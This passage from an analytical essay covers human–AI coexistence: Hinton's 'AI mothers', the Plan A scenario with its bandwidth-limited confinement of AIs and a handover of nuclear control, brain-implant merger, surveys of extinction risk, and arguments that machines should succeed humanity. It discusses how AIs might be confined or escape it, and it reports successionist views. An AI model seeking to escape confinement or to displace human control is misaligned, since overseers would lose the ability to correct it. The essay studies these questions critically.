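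People could try to deter the machines from crossing the border, but this would protect them only while they could still do the machines serious damage. A third party could police the border, much as Tegmark's gatekeeper prevents a second superintelligence from being created. But a guard able to restrain a superintelligence would probably have to be one too, and people would then depend on the guard's goals instead of the machines'.

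The border would restrict people as well. Machines that feared a rival superintelligence would have reason to inspect the human zone and forbid some kinds of research there. People who chose separation to escape the machines might still live under their surveillance.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Under guardianship, machines would be in charge, but people would try to make them kind. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed a version of this at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He thinks people will fail to keep AI submissive once it is much smarter than they are. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has made it hard for a mother to ignore her baby's crying, and Hinton wants developers to build a similar instinct into AI. He expects that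 most AI mothers wouldn't want to remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die.

This last step is sound if the system has the instinct to begin with, because, as Omohundro argues, a system has reason to protect the goals it already has. But Hinton admits that he doesn't know how to create the instinct, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training can reward caring behaviour without producing the motive behind it. Evolution had far longer than developers would have to shape maternal care, and some mammals still abandon their young when food is short.

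"Controls" also overstates a baby's power over its mother. A baby can get milk by crying, but it doesn't decide where the family lives. Human mothers usually want their children to become independent, whereas people under an AI mother might remain dependent permanently. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagreed with Hinton's framing and argued for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

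Even a devoted mother doesn't always give a child what it wants. In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers explained part of the reason. A mother is equally related to all her children, but a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another month of milk benefits the child by *B* and harms a future sibling by *C*. Natural selection favours a mother who stops when *C* is greater than *B*, but a child who demands more until *C* is greater than 2*B*. When *C* is between *B* and 2*B*, they are in conflict, although the mother neglects neither child. An AI that cared equally about eight billion people would constantly have to refuse some of them. It might move a city to make room for a reservoir and be right about the total benefit, but the residents could not overrule it.

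### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a slower route to guardianship. Its scenario, called Plan A, is mainly a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, "AI 2027", which forecast disaster. The group says it doesn't expect governments to carry out the plan, but it predicts what would happen if they did.

In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, a year before AI could have taken over all AI research. Companies publish their research, which lets dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Governments adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", under which a country that cheats risks losing its AI hardware. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030.

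Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the delay is meant to work. He contributed some of the plan's writing but speaks only for himself. Inspectors from both countries would track about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can audit. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the hidden chips. In the mid-2030s, AI development would pause at the level of the most brilliant humans, and billions of these AIs would spend years working on alignment. They would also make everyone rich, with Americans receiving a dividend of $25,000 each in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

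People would rely on confinement until they could trust these AIs. The data centres' connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and copying them has to take at least 20 years, all outgoing traffic would have to stay below about 25 kilobits a second (1.6 × 10¹³ bits / 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), roughly half the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem. That is about 500 words of plain text a second, which would be plenty for a research institute but very little for AIs that run much of an economy. Larger models, many separate data centres or careful filtering would allow more traffic. Still, the more useful the AIs are to the outside world, the harder it is to confine them, and Alexander accepts that these methods would not hold a superintelligence.

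Around 2040, once people were very certain that the AIs were aligned, they would hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons. Humans would keep the "policy layer", so a president would still make everyday decisions, but an AI would refuse to launch the missiles for someone attempting a coup.

Whoever controls the weapons can also move matters from one layer to the other, so only the AIs' motives would keep the division in place. People would give up their ability to take power back in return for protection from one another. Plan A's main advantage over Hinton's proposal is that people would have about ten years to study AIs near the human level before making that exchange. Whether this is enough depends on how well the results carry over to much cleverer AIs. In a forum discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors wrote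 that people should by then mostly be handing matters over to the AIs, but conceded that it might be very difficult to make AIs competent enough at philosophy to deserve this.

Another forum post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, objects that the plan's ending turns today's distribution of wealth into permanent property rights in space. Some people would buy up others' galaxies, leaving an underclass that would be rich by 2026 standards but could never catch up.

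### Whether people would accept a handover

Critics call the idea of putting AI in charge "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people in San Francisco's AI world regard it as one of the better outcomes, but finds it hard to see what democracy or consent would mean under it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He compares it to the old claim that autocrats decide faster and better, and wants democratic institutions to govern AI.

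The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that statement in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that handover is a bad solution but thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is worse or would collapse. Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control by using aligned AIs to monitor and contain the others. This would require a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says Barak doesn't know how to set one. Amodei's position has a similar gap, because elected governments would need some way to enforce their decisions on machines far more capable than they are.

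The philosopher Émile P. Torres argued in October 2026 that Plan A's supporters have not thought through the transition from human to AI rule, and that this transition could lead to war among people. Torres presents the war as a hypothesis and advocates only debate and persuasion. Torres starts from the claim that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI to take over.

That claim is exaggerated, since some people do want it, but a war would require far fewer than 8.3 billion opponents. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. If each independently had a 90% chance of accepting a handover, the chance that all nine would accept would be 39% (0.9⁹). In Plan A, countries other than the United States and China have little real say, including Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal. A government that expected to be permanently weaker after 2040 would have the same reason to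 attack early as the humans in the two-period bargaining example. Officers who had sworn to defend an elected government might also refuse to give its weapons to a machine.

*The Singleton Paradox*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that a single AI making the central decisions for whole societies could end war or trigger a catastrophic one between those who had such an AI and those trying to build one.

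Plan A offers a partial reply, summarised in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. It argues that an uncontrolled race is itself likely to cause war, because countries that are falling behind would have strong reasons to sabotage the leader's data centres or attack before it could deploy a superintelligence. On this view, both paths are dangerous, but the slower one at least gives governments time to negotiate. Plan A would also share AI and its profits with other countries, so they would have less to gain by fighting.

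The reply is persuasive about the race but doesn't fully answer Torres. Shared wealth gives people little reason to fight over money, but many nations have fought for independence at great economic cost. The planners also couldn't wait indefinitely for everyone to agree. Alexander expects the agreement between the United States and China to hold for a decade or two, so the pressure to hand over power would grow whether or not the public had accepted the idea.

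### From Licklider to brain implants

If people merged with machines, they would not have to hand power over to a separate species. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider gave an early version of this idea in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85% of it went on preparing to think, for example by plotting graphs. A computer could do that work while the person set goals and judged the results.

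Licklider modelled the symbiosis of humans and machines on that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp can't feed without the tree. In the common fig, however, a wasp that enters a fig on a female tree pollinates it but dies without offspring, because it can't lay eggs there. Licklider expected the symbiosis of humans and machines to end after perhaps ten years or five hundred, because he thought machines would probably come to outdo the brain at most things.

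Kurzweil's proposal would remove this time limit by moving the computer into the brain. He expects tiny robots in the brain to connect it to computers in the 2030s. The non-biological part of a person's intelligence would then grow until it did most of the thinking.

Brain implants in 2026 were much more modest. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, said in January that 21 people had enrolled in its trials. Synchron, a competitor that places electrodes inside a blood vessel, had implanted its device in ten people in early trials. Most participants are paralysed, and the implants let them control a computer by trying to move. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second in 2024, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

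Implants can also decode attempted speech. A Stanford team reported 62 words a minute in 2023, with about one word in four wrong. A team at the University of California, Davis, reported over 97% accuracy in 2024, at about 32 words a minute. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so at five letters a word, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits per second, and ordinary conversation is about 13.

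These devices greatly help people who can't move or speak, but they restore abilities that other people already have. They also mainly read signals from the brain. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which send signals to the auditory nerve, but no implant can yet convey an idea faster than reading.

### Whether the brain would hold the merger back

Better electrodes may not solve this, because the slow part could be the brain itself. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second in tasks from typing to competitive video games, while their senses take in about a billion. Musk hopes implants will help people keep up with AI, but Zheng and Meister argue that a telephone would work as well. Their estimate covers what people can express or do, and a direct connection might pick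 up thoughts that never become words or movements. However, nobody has shown that it would make anyone think faster.

Suppose a job takes a merged person 100 seconds, 10 for the biological part and 90 for the machine part. If the machine part becomes a thousand times faster, the job takes 10.09 seconds, about a tenth of the original time. Speeding up the machine part further would save less than 1% of what remains. A rival with no biological part that did the whole job a thousand times faster would finish in 0.1 seconds, about a hundredth of the merged person's time.

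This objection is strong if merged people have to compete with machines on speed, but much weaker if they only choose goals, since picking one of a thousand plans takes about 10 bits, which a human can output in about a second. But someone would first have to understand the plans, which the machine part would have written. Merged people who wanted better results would be tempted to leave more and more of the choosing to the machine part, just as companies are tempted to drop a human check that lowers accuracy. The machine part would then hold the power, and the biological part would remain only because the person was attached to it.

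### Whether the person would survive gradual replacement

People could avoid the bottleneck by replacing the brain too. Chalmers considers a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of his biological brain is left. It seems absurd to say that Dave died in any one month, when he had changed so little, and if he survived every month, he survived the whole process.

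Chalmers also argues that Dave would probably stay conscious. His behaviour would be the same throughout, so if his experience faded, he would keep insisting that he saw bright red while he saw a dull pink. Chalmers finds it implausible that somebody whose mind otherwise worked perfectly would be so wrong about his own experience.

Chalmers also takes seriously the argument that a person would not survive uploading. Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain and builds a digital copy while leaving him unharmed. Most people would say that the man is still Dave and the copy is somebody else, and destroying the man would hardly turn the copy into Dave. If replacing the brain all at once kills him, it is unclear why spreading the replacement over 100 months should save him. Chalmers leaves the question open but regards gradual replacement as the safest way to upload.

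The monthly argument has a familiar weakness, because the same reasoning implies that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time. If survival is a matter of degree, small losses can add up. A person who kept 99% of what mattered each month would have only 37% left after 100 months (0.99¹⁰⁰). Ordinary life involves large changes too. In *The Space Of Possible Minds*, the biologist Michael Levin asks whether the person we were before puberty still exists. He gives the example of caterpillars, which rebuild much of their brains as they become butterflies yet keep some of what they learned. He thinks the aim shouldn't be to stay the same.

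Chalmers's argument also fits merger poorly because it is most convincing when each new part does exactly what the old one did, and exact replacements would leave Dave as slow as before. Once his whole brain was artificial, engineers could run it a thousand times faster without changing how its parts fit together, and he might well remain the same person. But to match a superintelligence, he would probably need a different kind of mind as well as a faster one, and the argument gives him much less reason to think he would survive that change.

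### Symbiosis and the freedom of the parts

Agüera y Arcas thinks life has always advanced by joining simpler things together, and he sees people and AI as the latest such combination. He supports his claim about life with an experiment in which he and his colleagues at Google filled 8,192 strings of 64 bytes with random data. They repeatedly picked two strings at random, joined them, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. At first almost nothing happened. After several million rounds, programs that copied themselves had taken over, and one of them had 5,000 copies. He attributes this largely to symbiosis, because fragments that could copy only a little combined into programs that copied more.

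The experiment is good evidence that cooperation can build complexity without a designer. It is less useful for understanding what joining is like for the parts, because the only measure of success was how many copies a program made.

In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested that humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that they formed a single evolutionary individual, a whole that natural selection favours or eliminates as a unit, as it does an animal's body. In 2026 Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry also discussed AI as a possible major transition in evolution. After such a transition, parts that could once reproduce alone can usually do so only within the whole. The three put more emphasis than Rainey and Hochberg on the danger of AI systems that evolve outside human control.

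By this test, humans and AI are still far from being one individual. They reproduce independently, since people have children without AI and companies copy models whether or not their users have children. One model may also serve millions of people, who can switch to another at any time. A mitochondrion, by contrast, passes from mother to child inside the egg, so its future is tied to the host's. Families or countries might become tied to AI in a similar way if they passed their own systems down the generations and did well or badly together with them.

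Earlier evolutionary transitions gave the organisms that combined protection and greater numbers but took away much of their independence. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, while their free-living relatives usually have thousands. Human mitochondria need over a thousand kinds of protein but can make only 13, and genes in the cell's nucleus encode the rest. The cell also destroys mitochondria that work badly. Some conflict remains. In certain plants, mitochondrial genes stop the production of pollen, which carries no mitochondria to the next generation, and genes in the nucleus have evolved to restore it.

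Larger wholes also restrain their parts. Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, which leaves nearly all reproduction to the queen. Levin writes that the electrical networks connecting an animal's cells partly erase the cells' separate identities and let the body pursue goals that no cell could conceive of. Cancer cells drop out of these networks and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. Levin hopes for mutually beneficial relationships between very different beings, which he calls "synthbiosis". But a person who pursued their own goals inside a human–AI individual might look like a tumour to the rest of it.

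It isn't clear which partner people would be. They would resemble the mitochondria if they mainly supplied energy and maintenance, or the host if they kept control over what the whole passed on. But most host cells can no longer live without mitochondria, so even the dominant partner can't leave. A bacterium also had no plans or rights to lose, so the comparison, if anything, understates what people could lose. People who wanted the benefits of partnership without being absorbed would have to keep some farms, schools and governments running without AI. As in Lo and Zhao's model, fewer people would make that effort as AI became more reliable.

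## What experts and the public expect and want

Whether people would resist a handover to machines, as Torres predicts, depends partly on what they want. Surveys offer some evidence, but they variously measure forecasts (what people think will happen), preferences (what they would like to happen) and acceptance (what they would agree to on particular terms). The same person may expect machines to take control, hope that they don't, and still be willing to let an AI guard nuclear weapons if that would prevent a war.

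### What AI researchers expect

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

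AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It also asked some about the next 100 years only, and others about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 edition of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents and used the same wordings.

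| Edition and wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI advances in general | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 2023, inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2024, AI advances in general | 10% | 18.3% |

The median for the general wording doubled in a year, but this overstates how much opinion changed. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median can jump because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 52 of 101 researchers say 5% and the other 49 say 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if two researchers switch from 5% to 10%.

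The researchers also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in December 2024, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which makes it hard for an outsider to defer to it.

With a response rate of only 10%, the results could be heavily biased. Across the three wordings, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If none of the people who ignored the invitation would have given an answer that high, the true share would be only about 5% of those invited. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the bias is nearly that large. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as the whole group. This makes it unlikely that the result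 came from large numbers of alarmed researchers choosing to respond, though the views of those who didn't reply remain unknown.

The sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of three of these companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

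The AI Impacts answers also predate the incidents of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect in the long run. With so small a sample, even a random one, these figures could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points.

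### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, the wording about people's inability to control AI got a higher median than the one about AI advances in general. It should have been no higher, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to such a disaster. AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher just one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the two medians can't both be good estimates. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

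Researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend on how the question is worded. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 56 years apart.

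A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues found the largest effect. They showed people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The probabilities people gave for extinction were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates than other researchers. This is somewhat reassuring, but answers that can change so much are clearly not measurements of a known risk.

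Asking people to name their own worries gives different results from asking them about extinction. Portfolio reports that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam presents this as evidence that most AI researchers are not very worried about existential risk. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had already objected to how AI Impacts framed its question.

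The two surveys are compatible, however, because someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster may still worry more about something that is already happening. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Some surveys also use "catastrophe" for events that humanity would easily survive. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business continued as usual, but a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as catastrophic. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave a median probability of 62% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes $100 billion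 in damage or at least 50 deaths. Both results are weak evidence on whether humans and machines could live together.

### What the forecasts imply about coexistence

The AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment, which is its main weakness here because only extinction rules out coexistence in the plain sense. An answer of 10% could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how people divide their answers, but sees some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part.

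At least half the researchers surveyed put the total chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 10% or less. If they accept the incompatibility claim, that a singularity would certainly lead to one of those outcomes, they can't consistently put the chance of a singularity above 10%. So they must either doubt that a singularity will happen or believe that people could come through it in reasonable shape. The survey doesn't show which.

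A forecast is about what will happen, not what could happen. Someone might give extinction a 99% chance because they expect companies to be reckless, while believing that careful companies could build a superintelligence that was safe to live with. Someone else might give it 1% because they expect governments to ban the technology, even if they think no superintelligence would ever spare us.

### What people want from AI development

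AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if progress were faster, 34% if it were slower, and 29% if its pace stayed the same. The share preferring much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% in a year.

The American public is more pessimistic than the experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would escape human control. "Somewhat likely" could mean 10% to one person and 60% to another, so these figures are hard to compare with the researchers' estimates. But the Pew Research Center asked both groups the same question in a 2025 survey, and 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive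 effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults.

Portfolio reports another comparison, in which the public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of forecasts. The public's pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting faster progress.

Policy polls find strong support for caution, although campaign groups often commission them. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. About 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In Britain, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 found that 60% favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute survey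 in which 83% of Americans wanted to regulate or slow AI development, and 65% wanted American companies to pace it even without an agreement with China.

These answers group together views that differ in ways that matter for coexistence. A person who says "not until it is safe" could welcome living with a superintelligence one day, while a person who says "never" rejects the idea. Similarly, the 83% includes both people who want AI companies to meet safety standards, as carmakers do, and people who want them to stop.

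People outside the United States are often less worried about AI than Americans are. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the typical country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question was about everyday AI, so the answers don't show what South Koreans think of superintelligence.

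### Rights, merger and machine government

People's views of particular arrangements are harder to predict from their general attitude to AI. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has run a nationally representative survey about AI and morality since 2021. In 2023, 69% of American adults supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have feelings, 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A person can consistently oppose creating a being and still think it should have rights if it exists.

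The survey offers little evidence about whether people would support the property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose to make humans safer. People who want to protect sentient machines from cruelty might still not want them to own bank accounts, while others might accept the accounts if they made people safer, even without caring about the machines.

Most Americans also reject merging with machines to enhance healthy people. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 56% thought widespread use of brain chips to process information faster would be bad for society, and 13% thought it would be good. Only about 20% would want such a chip themselves. But 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people to move, as today's implants do. Opinion about enhancement might change if those devices became common and safe, although we can't tell from the poll by how much.

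In a 2021 survey, many people were willing to give software some formal political power. Spain's IE University asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Across the European countries, 51% were in favour, with support at 66% in Spain. In China, 75% were in favour, while 69% of Britons and 60% of Americans were against it. The national figures are rough because only about 250 people were surveyed per country, and the survey took place before most people had used a chatbot. Respondents may also have been expressing their opinion of politicians.

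None of these polls asked whether people would accept machines as humanity's successors, as the succession view recommends. The share of people who expect AI to destroy humanity doesn't show how many hold that view, because someone who thinks extinction is very likely might be horrified by it or indifferent to it.

### Whether almost nobody wants machines to take over

These polls support a weaker claim than Torres's. Clear majorities in the United States and Britain oppose building smarter-than-human AI under present conditions, and probably few of those people want it to rule them. The 5% of Americans who want fast, unregulated development doesn't measure support for a takeover, because most of them probably expect people to stay in charge. The European and Chinese answers about parliament suggest that opinion depends heavily on how much power machines would get and whom they would replace.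 The phrase "take over" also suggests force, so it would probably get less support than a description of Plan A, in which people voluntarily hand over control of the weapons and keep an elected president.

These preferences matter because any arrangement between humans and machines needs people's cooperation, at least while they can still obstruct it. Voters can remove a government that signs a handover agreement, and engineers can refuse to carry it out. American national security professionals may have doubts too. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of those surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute also supported that survey.

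But opposition in a poll may not lead to resistance. In the YouGov survey in which most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles emphasises that people can report this fear and keep using AI. Opponents could vote against or fight a public handover on a fixed date. But if control passed to machines through millions of convenient decisions, as *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, the same people might contribute to it while still telling pollsters they opposed it.

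## Whether it matters which species survives

Some AI researchers and entrepreneurs argue that people should accept machines as humanity's successors. Talk of rival species makes it easy to run three claims together:

- Machines *will* replace people, which is a forecast.
- Machines *may* replace people, meaning that this would be morally acceptable.
- Machines *should* replace people, meaning that this would be better than humanity carrying on.

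A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Butler saw machines as our successors and called for their destruction. Someone else might welcome a wiser successor but expect governments to ban it. Evolution doesn't connect the claims either, whether or not AI counts as a species. Rats that reach a remote island often wipe out ground-nesting birds by eating their eggs. The rats are fitter in the biologist's sense of leaving more descendants, but hardly anyone concludes that the birds ought to have died out.

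### The case for succession

The succession view is that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec presented a gentle version of it in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, and parents don't usually feel defeated when their children outdo them. He thought people should give the machines every advantage and bow out once they had nothing left to contribute, perhaps after a comfortable retirement at the machines' expense.

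The comparison between machines and children leaves out that machines could cause the end of the humanity they replace. Parents die whether or not they have children, but humanity might last for millions of years if nothing replaced it.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, argues mainly that succession is inevitable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons: humanity has no single authority that could decide against it, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The last reason is the weakest, since the most intelligent people seldom run countries. Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be bad, as death usually is. Sutton also welcomes succession because he sees the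 change from life that copies itself to minds that other minds design as a great step in the history of the universe, and he thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. But designed minds could be cruel or miserable, so we would need to know what they were like before taking pride in creating them.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, includes that condition. He wants a "worthy successor", which TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* describes as more capable and intelligent than people. In his own writing he also requires it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers, so a mindless machine that killed everyone wouldn't qualify. At a symposium he held on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences, one guest suggested that AI could remain a tool. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*,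 Faggella called the guest brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) objects that superior beings would not automatically have a right to take over. This seems correct, since a neighbour who is cleverer and kinder than you has no claim to your house. Shapiro, who once believed in succession, adds that people try to preserve many other forms of life, while machines might be indifferent to them.

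A forum post, *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, offers a psychological explanation of the view's appeal. People who build a technology that they think could end humanity feel a tension, and they can resolve it by deciding that humanity's end would be good. This may well explain why some of them hold the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

The label also leaves out many technologists who, as Torres (2026) points out in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, reject succession by AI but still want uploaded or enhanced humans to replace the biological species. Either outcome could be bad for people who want to stay biological.

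### Musk's "biological bootloader"

Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls that in August 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer by loading its much larger operating system. On 5 October 2026, Musk instead described how humans could succeed in that role, posting that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

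Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026) says Musk's post "seems to mean" that humanity would fulfil its purpose by building an AI that tramples it. His company xAI did not immediately reply to Mother Jones' question. Torres reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Dean Ball also thought the post was about replacing humans. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that Musk still voices concern about AI safety.

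Musk's later remarks point towards coexistence without human control. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) quotes him in October as saying that people could hardly stay in charge if there were a million times more digital than biological intelligence, and that he hoped AI would be nice to us. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports him saying on 1 December that he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI develop.

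The metaphor also fits this reading, because a boot loader normally stays on the computer after it has finished, with nothing more to do. But the success Musk described would be just as complete if no humans were left, which is a good reason for the alarm, whatever he intended.

### Loyalty to humanity

Musk has also faced this argument. Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google* relays his testimony that Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "speciesist for being pro-human". The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the word in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. He argued that people who discount an animal's pain because the animal isn't human make the same mistake as racists, because equal pain matters equally whoever feels it.

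If machines had interests, Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests would cover them too. It would give equal weight to people's interest in staying alive, so it doesn't imply that machines should replace us. It could count against our survival only if machines turned out to have far more interests than we do, or far stronger ones.

Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favouring humans and racism in his essay "The Human Prejudice", published posthumously in 2006. A racist asked why skin colour matters usually makes some further claim, such as a false one about intelligence. Williams thought that "she's a human being" is a reason that needs no further claim to support it. He also thought people could favour humans without believing that humans matter most to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He imagined wise, benevolent aliens who conclude that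 things would be better without us. He thought "Which side are you on?" would be the right question to ask a human who agreed to help them, and that such a person would have misunderstood something.

Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who doubts their own side. He is right that loyalty can't justify everything. A father may rescue his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's, but he may not kill the stranger's daughter to get a kidney for his own. Still, this moderate loyalty is enough to justify rejecting succession, since people would only be refusing to give up their own lives and homes, though it wouldn't entitle them to mistreat machines.

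Living people also have rights that don't depend on loyalty. A couple can't evict their neighbours just because the couple would raise more and happier children in the house. Similarly, the value of future machines wouldn't override the rights of the eight billion people already here. This argument rules out killing people or taking what they live on. It has much less force against the retirement Moravec describes, in which people live out their lives in comfort and have few children or none.

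Anyone who objects to machines replacing humanity has to say why it matters that humanity continues. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that humanity would die out soon after them. Moravec could answer that machines would carry on our projects. That would probably comfort a physicist who wants research to continue more than someone who wants grandchildren.

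### If machines are not conscious

The succession view depends on the successors having lives that are worth something, and nobody knows whether a machine can have experiences. If well-being requires experience and the machines have none, replacing people would leave an impressive civilisation with no one to benefit from it.

Commercial pressure might not produce conscious machines. The forum post *Digital Minds* points out that the designs that give rise to consciousness may have little or no commercial value, although some prominent researchers are trying to build systems with features that theorists associate with consciousness. If conscious software proved useful, companies could copy it so easily that its population might grow very rapidly.

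People can't safely ignore machines' interests just because it's uncertain whether machines are conscious. Some philosophers think a being with goals of its own could matter morally even if it had no experiences. A mistake about consciousness could also be terrible, because people might hand the future to machines that feel nothing or mistreat billions of machines that feel a great deal.

### Whether permanent control would be slavery

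Alva Noë, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the singularity science fiction. But in New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'*, he objects to a common plan to survive it by giving superintelligent machines human values. He argues that if the machines can't have values, the plan is only about making appliances safe. If they can, they are persons, and to call for imposing our values on them is "nothing less than to advocate for slavery". He thinks people would instead have to persuade such machines that human lives matter.

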